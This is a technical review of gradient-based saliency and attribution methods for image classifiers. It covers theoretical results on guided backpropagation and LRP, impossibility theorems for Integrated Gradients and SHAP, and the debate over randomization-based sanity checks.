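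GradientSHAP reduces Integrated Gradients' dependence on any one baseline by drawing many baselines at random from the dataset and averaging the results. A crow's black feathers, which score zero against an all-black baseline, then get a nonzero score because most of the baselines are not black at that spot. The map now shows what distinguishes the image from typical images in the dataset, so the feathers may score low if all of those images show crows.

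Methods that remove features require the same choice in another form, because a network can't normally run with an input missing and something has to replace it. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two main ways to define v(S) for Shapley values. One replaces the absent features with baseline values, or with values from other examples, regardless of the features that remain. The other averages the output over inputs that agree with the original on the features in S. The two definitions coincide only when the features are statistically independent, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Suppose that two features are always equal in the data. The first definition then feeds the model inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data, so the scores depend partly on how the model responds to them. The second avoids such inputs but requires an estimate of which inputs are likely given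 each subset of features, which is difficult for images.

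## Mathematical results on what attributions can tell

Guided backpropagation maps look clean for reasons that have little to do with the network's decision. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that, in a network simple enough to analyse, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever class the map is meant to explain.

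### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

Their network consists of the image, one convolutional layer with a ReLU, and a final layer that gives the logits. All its weights are random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, so it has learned nothing. Let y be a small patch of the image, wᵢ a filter, and vᵢ the weight that connects the filter's output at that patch to the chosen logit. The filter responds if wᵢ·y, the sum of the products of matching entries, is positive. Apart from a scale factor, the patch's contribution to the guided backpropagation map is

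Σᵢ ReLU(vᵢ) × wᵢ × [1 if wᵢ·y > 0, otherwise 0]

With many filters, this sum behaves like an average, and because vᵢ and wᵢ are independent, the average is the product of two factors. The first is the average of ReLU(vᵢ), a positive constant that is the same for every class. The second is the average filter, with every filter that does not respond counted as zero. For example, draw a patch of two pixels as an arrow pointing east. The filters that respond are arrows pointing anywhere in the eastern half of the circle. Their north and south components cancel on average, so the average filter points east, in the same direction as the patch. The result for each patch is therefore a scaled copy of that patch, and together the copies form the image.

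The class affects this calculation only through the weights vᵢ. The backward ReLU, which is what Nie et al. call the step that sets negative signals to zero, gives these weights a positive average for every class. Without that step, the weights average to zero and the copies of the image cancel. The plain gradient of the same network is therefore close to random noise, which accurately reflects the network's random weights.

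The proof also requires all patches to be about equally bright, because the average filter has the direction of the patch but not its length. Otherwise, the map still shows the input image, but with the brightness of its patches evened out.

Small filters matter because the average needs fewer filters to settle when each filter contains fewer numbers. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 numbers, and Nie and colleagues estimate that thousands of such filters would bring the error below 0.1. Each unit in a fully connected layer has a weight for every value in the image, or about 150,000 weights for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so by the same estimate the layer would need over 5,000 times as many units. They found the same pattern in experiments with random weights, where a convolutional layer with 256 filters returned a recognisable cat and a fully connected layer with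 4,096 units returned noise. Even after they shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels, 70,000 fully connected units gave a worse picture than 64 filters.

The DeconvNet ignores whether a filter responded on the forward pass, so in this network its filters average to zero and it also returns noise. With a max-pooling layer, the DeconvNet approximately recovers the image too, with some texture-like flaws, because the layer mostly sends signals back to places where the filter responded. This probably explains why, in *Striving for Simplicity*, the DeconvNet showed no recognisable structure for the higher layers of the network without pooling.

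For trained networks, Nie and his co-authors give an argument and experiments but no proof. They used VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network from 2014. Its trained filters do not respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so guided backpropagation returns the image with part of the background missing. They argue that this partial image is nearly the same for every class because any two units in the first fully connected layer have very similar distributions of weights. That inference is weak because two units can have the same distribution of weights but have their large weights on different inputs.

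The experiments are more convincing. Across 10,000 photographs, the maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far less with guided backpropagation and the DeconvNet than with plain gradients. When a photograph of a panda was altered imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat, the gradient map changed a great deal and the guided backpropagation map hardly at all. So in a trained network, the guided backpropagation map contains some information about the model, namely which image patches get through the convolutional layers, but very little about why the network chose one class over another.

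### Why later layers can drop out

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) examined a wider range of methods that replace the gradient with another backward rule, including several versions of LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation, PatternAttribution, guided backpropagation and the DeconvNet. Only DeepLIFT produced maps that depended properly on the later layers. The network separates one class from another in its last layer, so a map that does not depend on that layer cannot explain the network's choice.

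The finding does not cover ε-LRP. In a ReLU network that rule reduces to gradient times input, and the three authors class it with the gradient methods, which don't have this problem. Their proof concerns a rule that keeps only positive contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [max(0, aᵢwᵢⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, aₖwₖⱼ)] × Rⱼ

The symbols are the same as in the ε-LRP formula, where R is a unit's share of the score. Each step back through a layer multiplies the list of shares by a matrix, which under this rule has no negative entries. A product of many such matrices tends towards a rank-one matrix, which turns every list it multiplies into a multiple of one fixed list.

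A network with two units per layer is enough to show the effect. Suppose that at every layer the first unit passes 0.7 of its share to the first unit below and 0.3 to the second, while the second unit passes 0.4 to the first and 0.6 to the second. An explanation of "cat" starts with the whole score on the first unit, and an explanation of "dog" starts with it on the second.

| Layers passed | Shares when explaining "cat" | Shares when explaining "dog" |
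|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 6 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.571, 0.429) |

Each layer multiplies the gap between the two explanations by 0.3, so after six layers they are nearly identical. Geometrically, the possible results of each layer lie in a cone between the columns of the matrix, and the cone narrows with every layer. A negative entry can prevent this narrowing. If the second unit passes −0.4 instead of 0.4 to the first unit below, three layers turn the two starting lists into (0.103, 0.345) and (−0.460, −0.012), which still point in very different directions.

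The theorem of Sixt and colleagues excludes sequences of matrices whose limit has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. For non-negative columns, the second case means that two units send nothing to any common unit below. These exclusions matter for convolutional layers, where filters of one pixel by one pixel never mix neighbouring locations, so the shares converge only within each location. Larger filters overlap, so the convergence spreads across the image, though more slowly than in fully connected layers.

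The theorem describes an endless sequence of layers, so the paper also measures how close real networks come to its limit. The test passed two random lists of shares from a late layer back to the start and compared their directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions match. Every method tested reached at least 0.99, except ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and an LRP rule that gave unusually large weight to negative contributions. In a network of only six layers, the positive-only rule exceeded 0.999999. PatternAttribution also converged, but the explanation rests on measurements of one set of trained values. For guided backpropagation, the paper refers to the analysis by Nie and his co-authors.

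This convergence makes a method's maps for different classes look alike. On 200 photographs, the three authors compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1 and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. One photograph showed both a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, and the positive-only rule gave almost identical maps for the two.

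The version of DeepLIFT they tested also keeps positive and negative contributions apart, but it lets them cross over, so a negative change that passes through a negative weight becomes positive. When they removed the crossing, DeepLIFT converged like the rest, which is good evidence that they had found the cause of the convergence.

Users of LRP had noticed the weak dependence on class and had begun to combine rules, using ε-LRP for the final fully connected layers and a mostly positive rule for the convolutional ones. Sixt and his co-authors tested this combination too. With it, the later layers of VGG-16 could change how strongly each region of the map showed up, but not which details appeared within a region. In ResNet-50, a deeper network with only one fully connected layer, the combination didn't prevent convergence across the whole image.

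The problem went unnoticed partly because the standard test photographs each contain one kind of object, so nobody had reason to compare maps for two classes. Without a correct map for comparison, researchers could also easily blame an odd result on the network. According to the paper, such maps may still be useful when local image features are enough to decide the answer and there is no evidence against it, with brain scans of Alzheimer's patients as a suggested example.

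### Gradients and the classifier's decision

The plain gradient depends on every layer, so neither of these results counts against it. It has a different weakness, which comes from taking the gradient of a logit. The step that turns logits into probabilities is the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 7 and 5. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the image, g(x), to every logit therefore leaves all probabilities and predicted labels unchanged. But it adds the gradient of g, which can be anything, to the gradient of each logit.

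Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried this on a trained VGG19, a 19-layer relative of VGG-16. They summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the top left corner of the photograph, whether the map was for a football, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same. Further training would not remove the addition, because the addition does not change the error that training reduces.

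The two versions of VGG19 are the same classifier, so a map that differs between them must partly describe something other than the classification. Attribution methods that use logits can have this problem even if they satisfy implementation invariance, because that axiom applies to whatever the user treats as the output. The gradient of the difference between two logits, such as "rooster" minus "hen", avoids the problem because g is added to both logits and cancels. Using probabilities also avoids it, but doesn't solve every problem with gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret also constructed cases in which the gradient of the training error changes a lot while the error itself barely changes.

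Nobody deliberately adds such a function in normal use, and ordinary gradient maps do tend to fall on the object. Training doesn't require this, so Srinivas and Fleuret asked why it happens. Their hypothesis starts from reading a classifier as a model of what the images in each class look like. If the exponential of each class's logit is proportional to how probable an image is among images of that class, the softmax formula gives the correct class probabilities, provided all classes are equally common. The gradient of the "rooster" logit then shows which changes would make the image more typical of roosters.

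That would explain why the maps look sensible and why they can mislead. Feathers make an image more typical of a rooster, so they would appear on the map, but they also make it more typical of a hen, so they don't help distinguish the two.

To test the hypothesis, the two authors trained an 18-layer network on small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra loss term that pushed the logits towards this reading. The gradient maps became more structured and did better on measures of explanation, but accuracy fell from 78.0 to 72.2 percent. Pushing the logits the other way had the opposite effect on the maps. The experiment shows that such training can produce good-looking gradients, but they say it is a conjecture that ordinary training does so by accident.

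### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that without further knowledge of the model, Integrated Gradients and SHAP can be no better than guessing at predicting how the output would change if a feature changed. People use these methods for such predictions and tend to regard them as more reliable because they use the network's true outputs or gradients and satisfy more of the axioms than the plain gradient does. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether to raise or lower some figure on the form, which researchers call recourse, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

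Three models with a single feature show why. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Rises with slope 2 to x = 0.75, then falls with slope 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Falls from 1 to 0.75 as x goes from 0 to 0.75, then equals x | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

With one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the two outputs. For the second model, Integrated Gradients averages a slope of 2 over three quarters of the line and −2 over the last quarter, which gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The first two models therefore get the same score, but raising x from 1 to 1.1 lifts the first output to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.8. The third model behaves like the first for every x above 0.75 but gets a score of zero. So a feature can have a positive score even when increasing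 it lowers the output, and a score of zero even when changing it affects the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to show that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem extends this to many features and to any rule for reading the scores. Suppose a user wants to decide between two behaviours near the input, for instance "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls", and sees only the attribution. Specificity is the chance that the user correctly answers "rises", taken for whichever rising model is hardest to recognise. Sensitivity is the corresponding chance of correctly answering "falls"; the word comes from medical testing and has nothing to do with sensitivity maps. For every method that is complete and linear, and every rule the user might adopt,

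specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Answering by coin toss scores 0.5 on both measures, and always answering "rises" scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. Both strategies reach the limit, so no way of interpreting attribution scores has a better guarantee than answers that ignore the model. An attribution method is "linear" in the narrow sense used here if, when a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both meet this condition.

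The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can take values outside the small neighbourhood the user cares about, and the baseline gives some weight to those values. A black baseline or one made up of training examples usually meets this condition. Second, the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with linear pieces elsewhere. This is true of ReLU networks of moderate size but not of linear models, and for linear models the scores do reveal the behaviour.

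The proof generalises the table. A model can be changed further from the input, where the baseline lies, without changing its behaviour near the input. Its output at the baseline can therefore take any value, and by completeness so can the score. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both, so a rising model and a falling model can have identical scores. A rule that uses only the score must output "falls" with the same probability h for both. It is then right about the falling model with probability h and about the rising model with probability 1 − h, so the two probabilities sum to 1.

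Two different models can share a score because any summary of a model loses some information. The theorem shows that they can differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about. Fokkema and colleagues had earlier shown that attributions that vary continuously with the input can fail to provide recourse near the boundary between two decisions. The newer theorem holds at every input that satisfies its assumptions.

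The plain gradient does better at one task, detecting whether tiny changes to a feature noticeably affect the output. Bilodeau and his co-authors prove that it can reach a specificity and sensitivity of 1, while complete and linear methods stay under the same limit as before, however small the changes. The changes must be small enough for the particular model. If a function is flat very close to the input and steep beyond that, the gradient would give the wrong answer for changes that reach the steep part.

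The theorem therefore makes the difference between sensitivity and contribution precise. In both of the first two models, an attribution of 1 correctly accounts for the output's change from 0 to 1, but it is a mistake to use it to predict how the output will respond to further changes in the input.

### From possible models to trained ones

A worst-case theorem shows that misleading models exist among those a network could represent, but it doesn't show that training produces them. Networks trained on real data may be closer to linear between baseline and input than the models in the proof, in which case the sign of a score would often match the sign of the slope. A user may also know something the theorem doesn't assume, such as that the model's output never falls as income rises. Bilodeau and his co-authors acknowledge this gap and address it in two ways.

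One result is a calculation for a simple set of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a bell curve and the input is 1. For baselines that average zero and are spread widely enough, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in 29 to 50 percent of the models. Even simple models can therefore produce misleading scores, although these models were untrained.

The other is a set of experiments with trained networks. The researchers used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and computed attributions for 20 test examples. To measure each feature's actual effect, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and recorded the output. They then checked how well the attributions predicted whether raising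 a feature would increase the output and whether that feature affected the output more than most others did.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better, but only on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to random guessing. Results for Integrated Gradients also depended on the baseline, and using the lowest feature values generally worked better than using all zeros. The researchers saw no way to know in advance which baseline would suit a given task.

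This is fairly strong evidence that the theorem's negative result also holds for small trained networks, at least for the two tasks. The image results are weaker evidence about heat maps in practice, because the researchers tested single pixels, ten at a time, while people who read a heat map normally care about regions such as a comb or a watermark. The networks were also small and the images simple, so the experiments don't show how often scores mislead in a large network.

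The paper's alternative is to test the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, the user changes it at random within that range many times and checks whether the output changes. If the feature has no effect there, the output never changes, so the test gives no false positives. Each run also reduces the chance of missing a real effect. The number of runs needed depends on how abruptly the output can change. Suppose it can change by at most 1 for each unit of change in the input, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 when a feature moves by up to 0.05. By the paper's formula, five runs detect such an effect in one feature 92 percent of the time. For ten features that may act only in combination, such as the pixels of a watermark, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to raise the detection rate above 90 percent, and the number grows exponentially with further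 features.

Direct queries thus require the user to choose one precise question, and they don't produce a map of the whole image. These limits are acceptable for someone who already suspects a watermark.

### Correlated features and retrained models

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by three independent researchers, claims that when features are correlated, and so carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it agrees with a given model's importance scores, stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce, and complete if it has no ties. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to completeness as a property of attributions.

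The proof takes four lines. Suppose two training runs produce models that rank income and debt in opposite orders. A ranking without ties has to put one of them first, and a stable ranking has to put the same one first for both models, so it disagrees with one of the models. The argument is sound, but most of the conclusion is already in the premise that the models disagree. The proofs were checked by computer, which rules out errors of logic but can't establish that the premise holds for a particular kind of model. For neural networks, the paper claims the premise holds only on the condition that training makes one feature in each correlated group dominant.

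The paper also misdescribes a theorem by Bilodeau and his co-authors. It credits them with proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but their theorem is about methods that have both properties.

The result concerns the overall importance of features in a dataset, compared across retrained models, whereas a saliency map explains one output of one model. Such a map can be faithful to its own network even if a retrained network would give a different map. The warning still matters in practice, since Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. Neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, so two equally accurate networks could well rely on different pixels, although the paper doesn't prove that they do. The paper proposes averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models and accepting ties. This average describes what the training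 procedure tends to produce, so explaining one particular network's decision would still require that network's own scores.

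## Tests that randomize the model or its labels

One way to test a saliency method without knowing the correct map is to replace the trained network with one that has learned nothing useful and compute the map again. If the map stays the same, it did not depend on what the network had learned, however sensible it looks.

Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea and called them sanity checks. In one they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, and in the other they trained a network on shuffled labels. The approach comes from statistics, where a randomization test compares a real experiment with one in which the experimenter has used randomization to break the connection under study. Every saliency method ignores some changes to the model or the data. The researchers advised rejecting a method for any task that depends on something the method ignores. Debugging a network,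 for example, requires a map that responds to the weights, because the weights contain any mistakes the network has learned.

In a linear model, the gradient is the weights, so randomizing the weights should give a random map. The product of gradient and input also changes, but each gradient value is still multiplied by the corresponding input value. Much of the later dispute was about this multiplication by the input.

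### Replacing the weights

The main network in the experiments was Inception v3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its five highest-scoring classes included the correct one for 93.9 percent of test images. Adebayo and his co-authors also trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of pictures of clothing. On unseen digits, the two networks reached 99.2 and 98.7 percent accuracy.

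"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used cascading randomization, which replaces a network's learned weights layer by layer, starting at the output. The paper drew small random weights from a bell curve centred on zero and recomputed the map after each step, until no learned weights remained. For Inception v3, this took 17 steps, each covering a block of layers. The paper also randomized single layers while leaving the others as trained, to see how much the map depended on each one. Drawing the random weights from a uniform distribution gave the same results.

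They compared the maps before and after with four measures. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, one using signed scores and the other using absolute values. Each ranks the pixels by score in both maps and compares the rankings, giving 1 if they match and about 0 if they are unrelated. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness and pattern patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. To check the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

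The gradient maps changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change in any network or dataset, whichever layers were randomized. For example, in a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the one produced after every weight had been randomized. This fits the proof by Nie and his co-authors that guided backpropagation roughly returns the input image in a network with random weights.

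Adebayo and his co-authors also listed Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but their measurements support this less clearly. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's structural similarity (SSIM) stayed near the top of the range, next to the two methods that failed. This is probably because Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs, and SSIM tends to be high for two smooth maps even if their bright areas lie in different places.

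For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison used the signs of the scores. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after several blocks had been randomized, so a person looking at the maps would think that little had changed. The rank correlation with the original maps also stayed high for absolute values, but for signed scores it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

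### Shuffling the labels

For the other test, Adebayo and his co-authors shuffled all the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8. They trained networks until their answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95 percent of the training images. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared saliency maps from these networks with maps from normally trained networks for the same test images.

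For example, suppose someone trains a network on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its saliency maps look the same as those from a network trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps explain nothing about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

One concern about randomizing a network's weights is that the result is unlike any network people would use. Training on shuffled labels addresses this concern, because the network is trained in the usual way and differs from a normal one in what it had to learn.

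The results were mostly similar to those of the weight test. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many signs changed but the digit's shape remained clearly visible. Adebayo and his co-authors thought an analyst could easily mistake these maps for legitimate explanations, even though the network couldn't recognise digits.

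### Why outlines survive

The input factor partly explains this. Adebayo and his co-authors multiplied the same image by two different lists of random numbers, with no network involved, and found that the input's structure dominated both products. The effect is strongest on MNIST, where background pixels are zero and stay zero whatever they are multiplied by.

The other part comes from convolution. They analysed a network that slides one filter of 3 by 3 pixels over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

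l(x) = Σ ReLU(zᵢⱼ)

where zᵢⱼ is the filter's response at position (i, j). Each ReLU is either on, if its input is positive, or off. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the ReLUs that are on. It therefore depends only on the pattern of on and off around that pixel.

Suppose the filter has weights −2, 1 and 2, and the brightness of a single row of pixels drops from 5 to 1, with the same values continuing past both ends. At the last bright pixel, the response is −2 × 5 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 1 = −3, so the ReLU outputs zero.

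| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU centred on the pixel | on | on | on | off | off | on | on | on |
| Gradient at the pixel | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 throughout both flat regions, although one is five times as bright as the other, and it differs from 1 only around the edge. The gradient map therefore looks like an outline drawing even though the network has learned nothing.

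With a single filter, the outline still depends on the weights. If the filter is mirrored to 2, 1 and −2, every ReLU in this row stays on and the edge disappears from the map. But a layer with many random filters probably marks edges in every direction, whatever its weights. Adebayo and his co-authors guessed that something similar happens in stacks of convolutional layers.

The researchers also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM resembled it most, and they also changed least under randomization. In a further experiment, the researchers blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges and computed the maps again. For these two methods, the new maps looked much like those of the full photograph.

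The resemblance to an edge detector's output proves little by itself, because an accurate map of a network that relies on outlines would also look like an outline. A method can also mark edges and still pass the test. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), SmoothGrad's map of the bird changes enough to pass as the weights are randomized, although it ends up looking like noisy edge detection rather than complete noise. The evidence against guided backpropagation is that its maps stay the same when the model changes. Their resemblance to edge detection mainly helps to explain why nobody had noticed.

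### The sign of the scores

The dispute began before the main paper came out, with a 2018 workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. In it, Adebayo and three co-authors reported that networks with random weights produce explanations that are visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained networks. They conjectured that low-level features dominate these explanations, and that a network's architecture largely determines those features even without training.

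Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, objected to the workshop paper's analysis. Their reply, *A Note about*, traced the result for their method to two choices in that analysis, which used absolute values and included pixels that always score zero. Nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black. With a black baseline, those pixels score zero in any network, so the maps from any two networks agree on most of the image.

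Pixels that are zero in both maps greatly raise the rank correlation. If a share p of the pixels is zero in both, and the absolute scores of the rest are unrelated, the correlation is 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²). That is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80 percent are. A correlation near 1 therefore gives almost no information about the network.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the weight test on 50 MNIST images. With signed scores, the correlation fell to zero. With absolute scores for the non-black pixels only, it fell sharply when the output layer was randomized and then levelled off around 0.4. They showed that this remaining correlation comes from the input factor, because multiplying the same digit by two unrelated random lists gives an average correlation of 0.424. They also displayed positive and negative scores separately, which showed parts of a handwritten 8 flipping from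 positive to negative as the weights became random. The sum of all the scores approached zero, as completeness requires when the logit for the original label collapses.

The main paper included signed correlations and reached the same result, so the two groups largely agree on the numbers but disagree about what matters to a user. Adebayo and his co-authors argued that a property such as the sum of the scores can't usually be seen in a heat map and won't change how people perceive it. Sundararajan and Taly conceded that people look at pictures rather than numbers and that displays needed more work, and they said they had not shown attribution methods to be trustworthy. Neither paper tested what viewers conclude from the maps. For Integrated Gradients, at least, the failure is largely due to leaving the signs out of the heat map. Showing the signs in two colours reveals more of the change,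 but the main paper found that the digit's shape was still clearly visible in such maps.

If the input factor causes the problem, removing it should help. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed Integrated Gradients with and without the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) while randomizing an Inception network from the top. From the third randomization step on, the maps without the factor looked random, while those with it still showed the image. The maps without the factor also had only about half the structural similarity to their originals. The team recommended that users look at both versions. The version without the factor shows average sensitivity and no longer satisfies completeness, so it can't be used to divide an output among the inputs.

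They ran the same test on text, using BERT, an early transformer, trained to judge whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. This time, randomization strongly changed the scores from both versions of Integrated Gradients, leaving a median similarity close to zero. The researchers had added up the scores across each token's list of numbers to get one score per token. Positive and negative scores largely cancelled, so no pattern from the input survived. This mechanism is plausible, although they averaged their measures over only ten examples for each kind of data. It means that a method's failure on photographs doesn't automatically carry over to text.

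### Images with only one thing in them

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a trained network and a random one can produce similar maps even when the attribution method is not at fault. This objection applies even with a signed score and a careful display. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background, so both networks respond mainly to the digit, and the correct maps for the two may look alike. Yona and Greenfeld suspected that ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, have the same problem to a lesser degree.

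They put this in terms of cause and effect. The task, meaning the set of images and their labels, affects the map in two ways: it determines what the trained network learns, and it determines which images the researcher tests. It therefore confounds the comparison between trained and random networks. Their remedy is to compare the networks over several tasks in which the same image could occur:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

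Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The original test is the special case with one natural task. A method is insensitive to the model only if the differences are about zero for the other tasks too.

So they designed tasks for which the correct map should differ from a random network's map, and compared the plain gradient with guided backpropagation.

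In one task, they deleted the bottom half of about half the digits and trained a network to tell complete digits from cut ones. On a complete digit, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and for a random one, although it had failed the original test on the same kind of image.

In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify what was added and another to identify the digit, each with 99 percent accuracy. Both methods highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps differed from the random network's.

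In the hardest task, each image combined two small photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The classes were split into two groups, one including espresso and banana and the other including baboon and payphone, and the label always came from the photograph in the first group. After further training on these images, an 18-layer network reached about 77 percent accuracy. For an image that combined an espresso with another picture, both methods gave positive scores only to the espresso. With a random network, or one without the further training, they highlighted both halves.

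The evidence consists of example maps rather than measurements over many images, and it covers only two methods. But one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. It also fits the earlier mathematical results better than it first seems to, because Nie and his co-authors found that the maps of a trained network show which image patches get through its convolutional layers, and training on a new task can change those layers. They and Sixt's team also found that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map whichever class it is meant to explain. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks and did not compare maps for two classes within one network, so their results don't address that fault.

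They concluded that the test, done properly, may be too weak for choosing between methods. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass it despite producing very different maps.

### Noise and the layers below

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Five of its six authors had also worked on the 2015 paper that introduced LRP, one of the methods being tested.

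They used three ImageNet classifiers and the first 1,000 validation images. In the weight test, guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, as Adebayo's team had found. For each map, they then blurred the 30 image regions with the highest average scores, one after another, and recorded how far the class probability fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the three gradient methods. They gave two reasons why the weight test, rather than the blurring test, might be misleading.

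The first is that noise does very well in it. For a patch in two maps A and B, the structural similarity index is

[(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where the μs are the average scores in the patch, the σ²s are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. If the scores in the two maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the second fraction almost vanishes. A method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would therefore get close to the best possible result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave statistically much like noise, so their low similarity after randomization may come partly from their erratic values and not from any close relation to what the network learned.

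A researcher could identify the random-number method by running it twice on the same network, because the two maps would differ. This check wouldn't work for the gradient, which is also erratic but gives the same map each time. Binder and his co-authors therefore say the weight-randomization test can't separate the effect of the random weights from the amount of noise in the maps.

Their other reason is that the early steps of cascading randomization change only the upper layers. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the untouched lower layers and g is the random upper ones. If φ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot respond to it whatever g is, so a faithful map must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization. In VGG-16, they left the layers up to the twelfth as trained, randomized the rest five times and computed LRP maps. A lake surface and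 a lawn stayed irrelevant throughout, while the outline of a fish and the contours of a golf ball stayed visible.

Strong signals also tend to remain strong. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups with the same number of activations, and those in one group are all five times as large as those in the other. Binder and his co-authors prove a formula for this case: if the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's exceeds it in only about 6 percent of random draws. The result holds for a single unit, but it suggests why regions that strongly activate the lower layers keep dominating the maps even though the output has changed.

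In some networks, randomizing a layer leaves even the output largely intact. A ResNet contains skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the result. When the team randomized one late layer of a 34-layer ResNet, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values. The LRP map hardly changed either, because most of the contribution ran through the skip connection. A similar map is correct for a network that still does much the same thing, so a method could score better on the test only by becoming less accurate.

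This argument is strongest for tests that randomize a single layer and for the early steps of the cascade. It is much weaker once every layer is random, as with the bone X-ray, because no trained lower layers remain to preserve anything.

The blurring test also has faults, as Binder and his co-authors admit. It feeds the network implausible images, and altering them differently can change the ranking. A good result also doesn't show that a map explains why the network chose one class over another. Guided backpropagation marks patches whose detail the network probably needs for almost any label, so blurring them would lower the probability even if the map were the same for every class.

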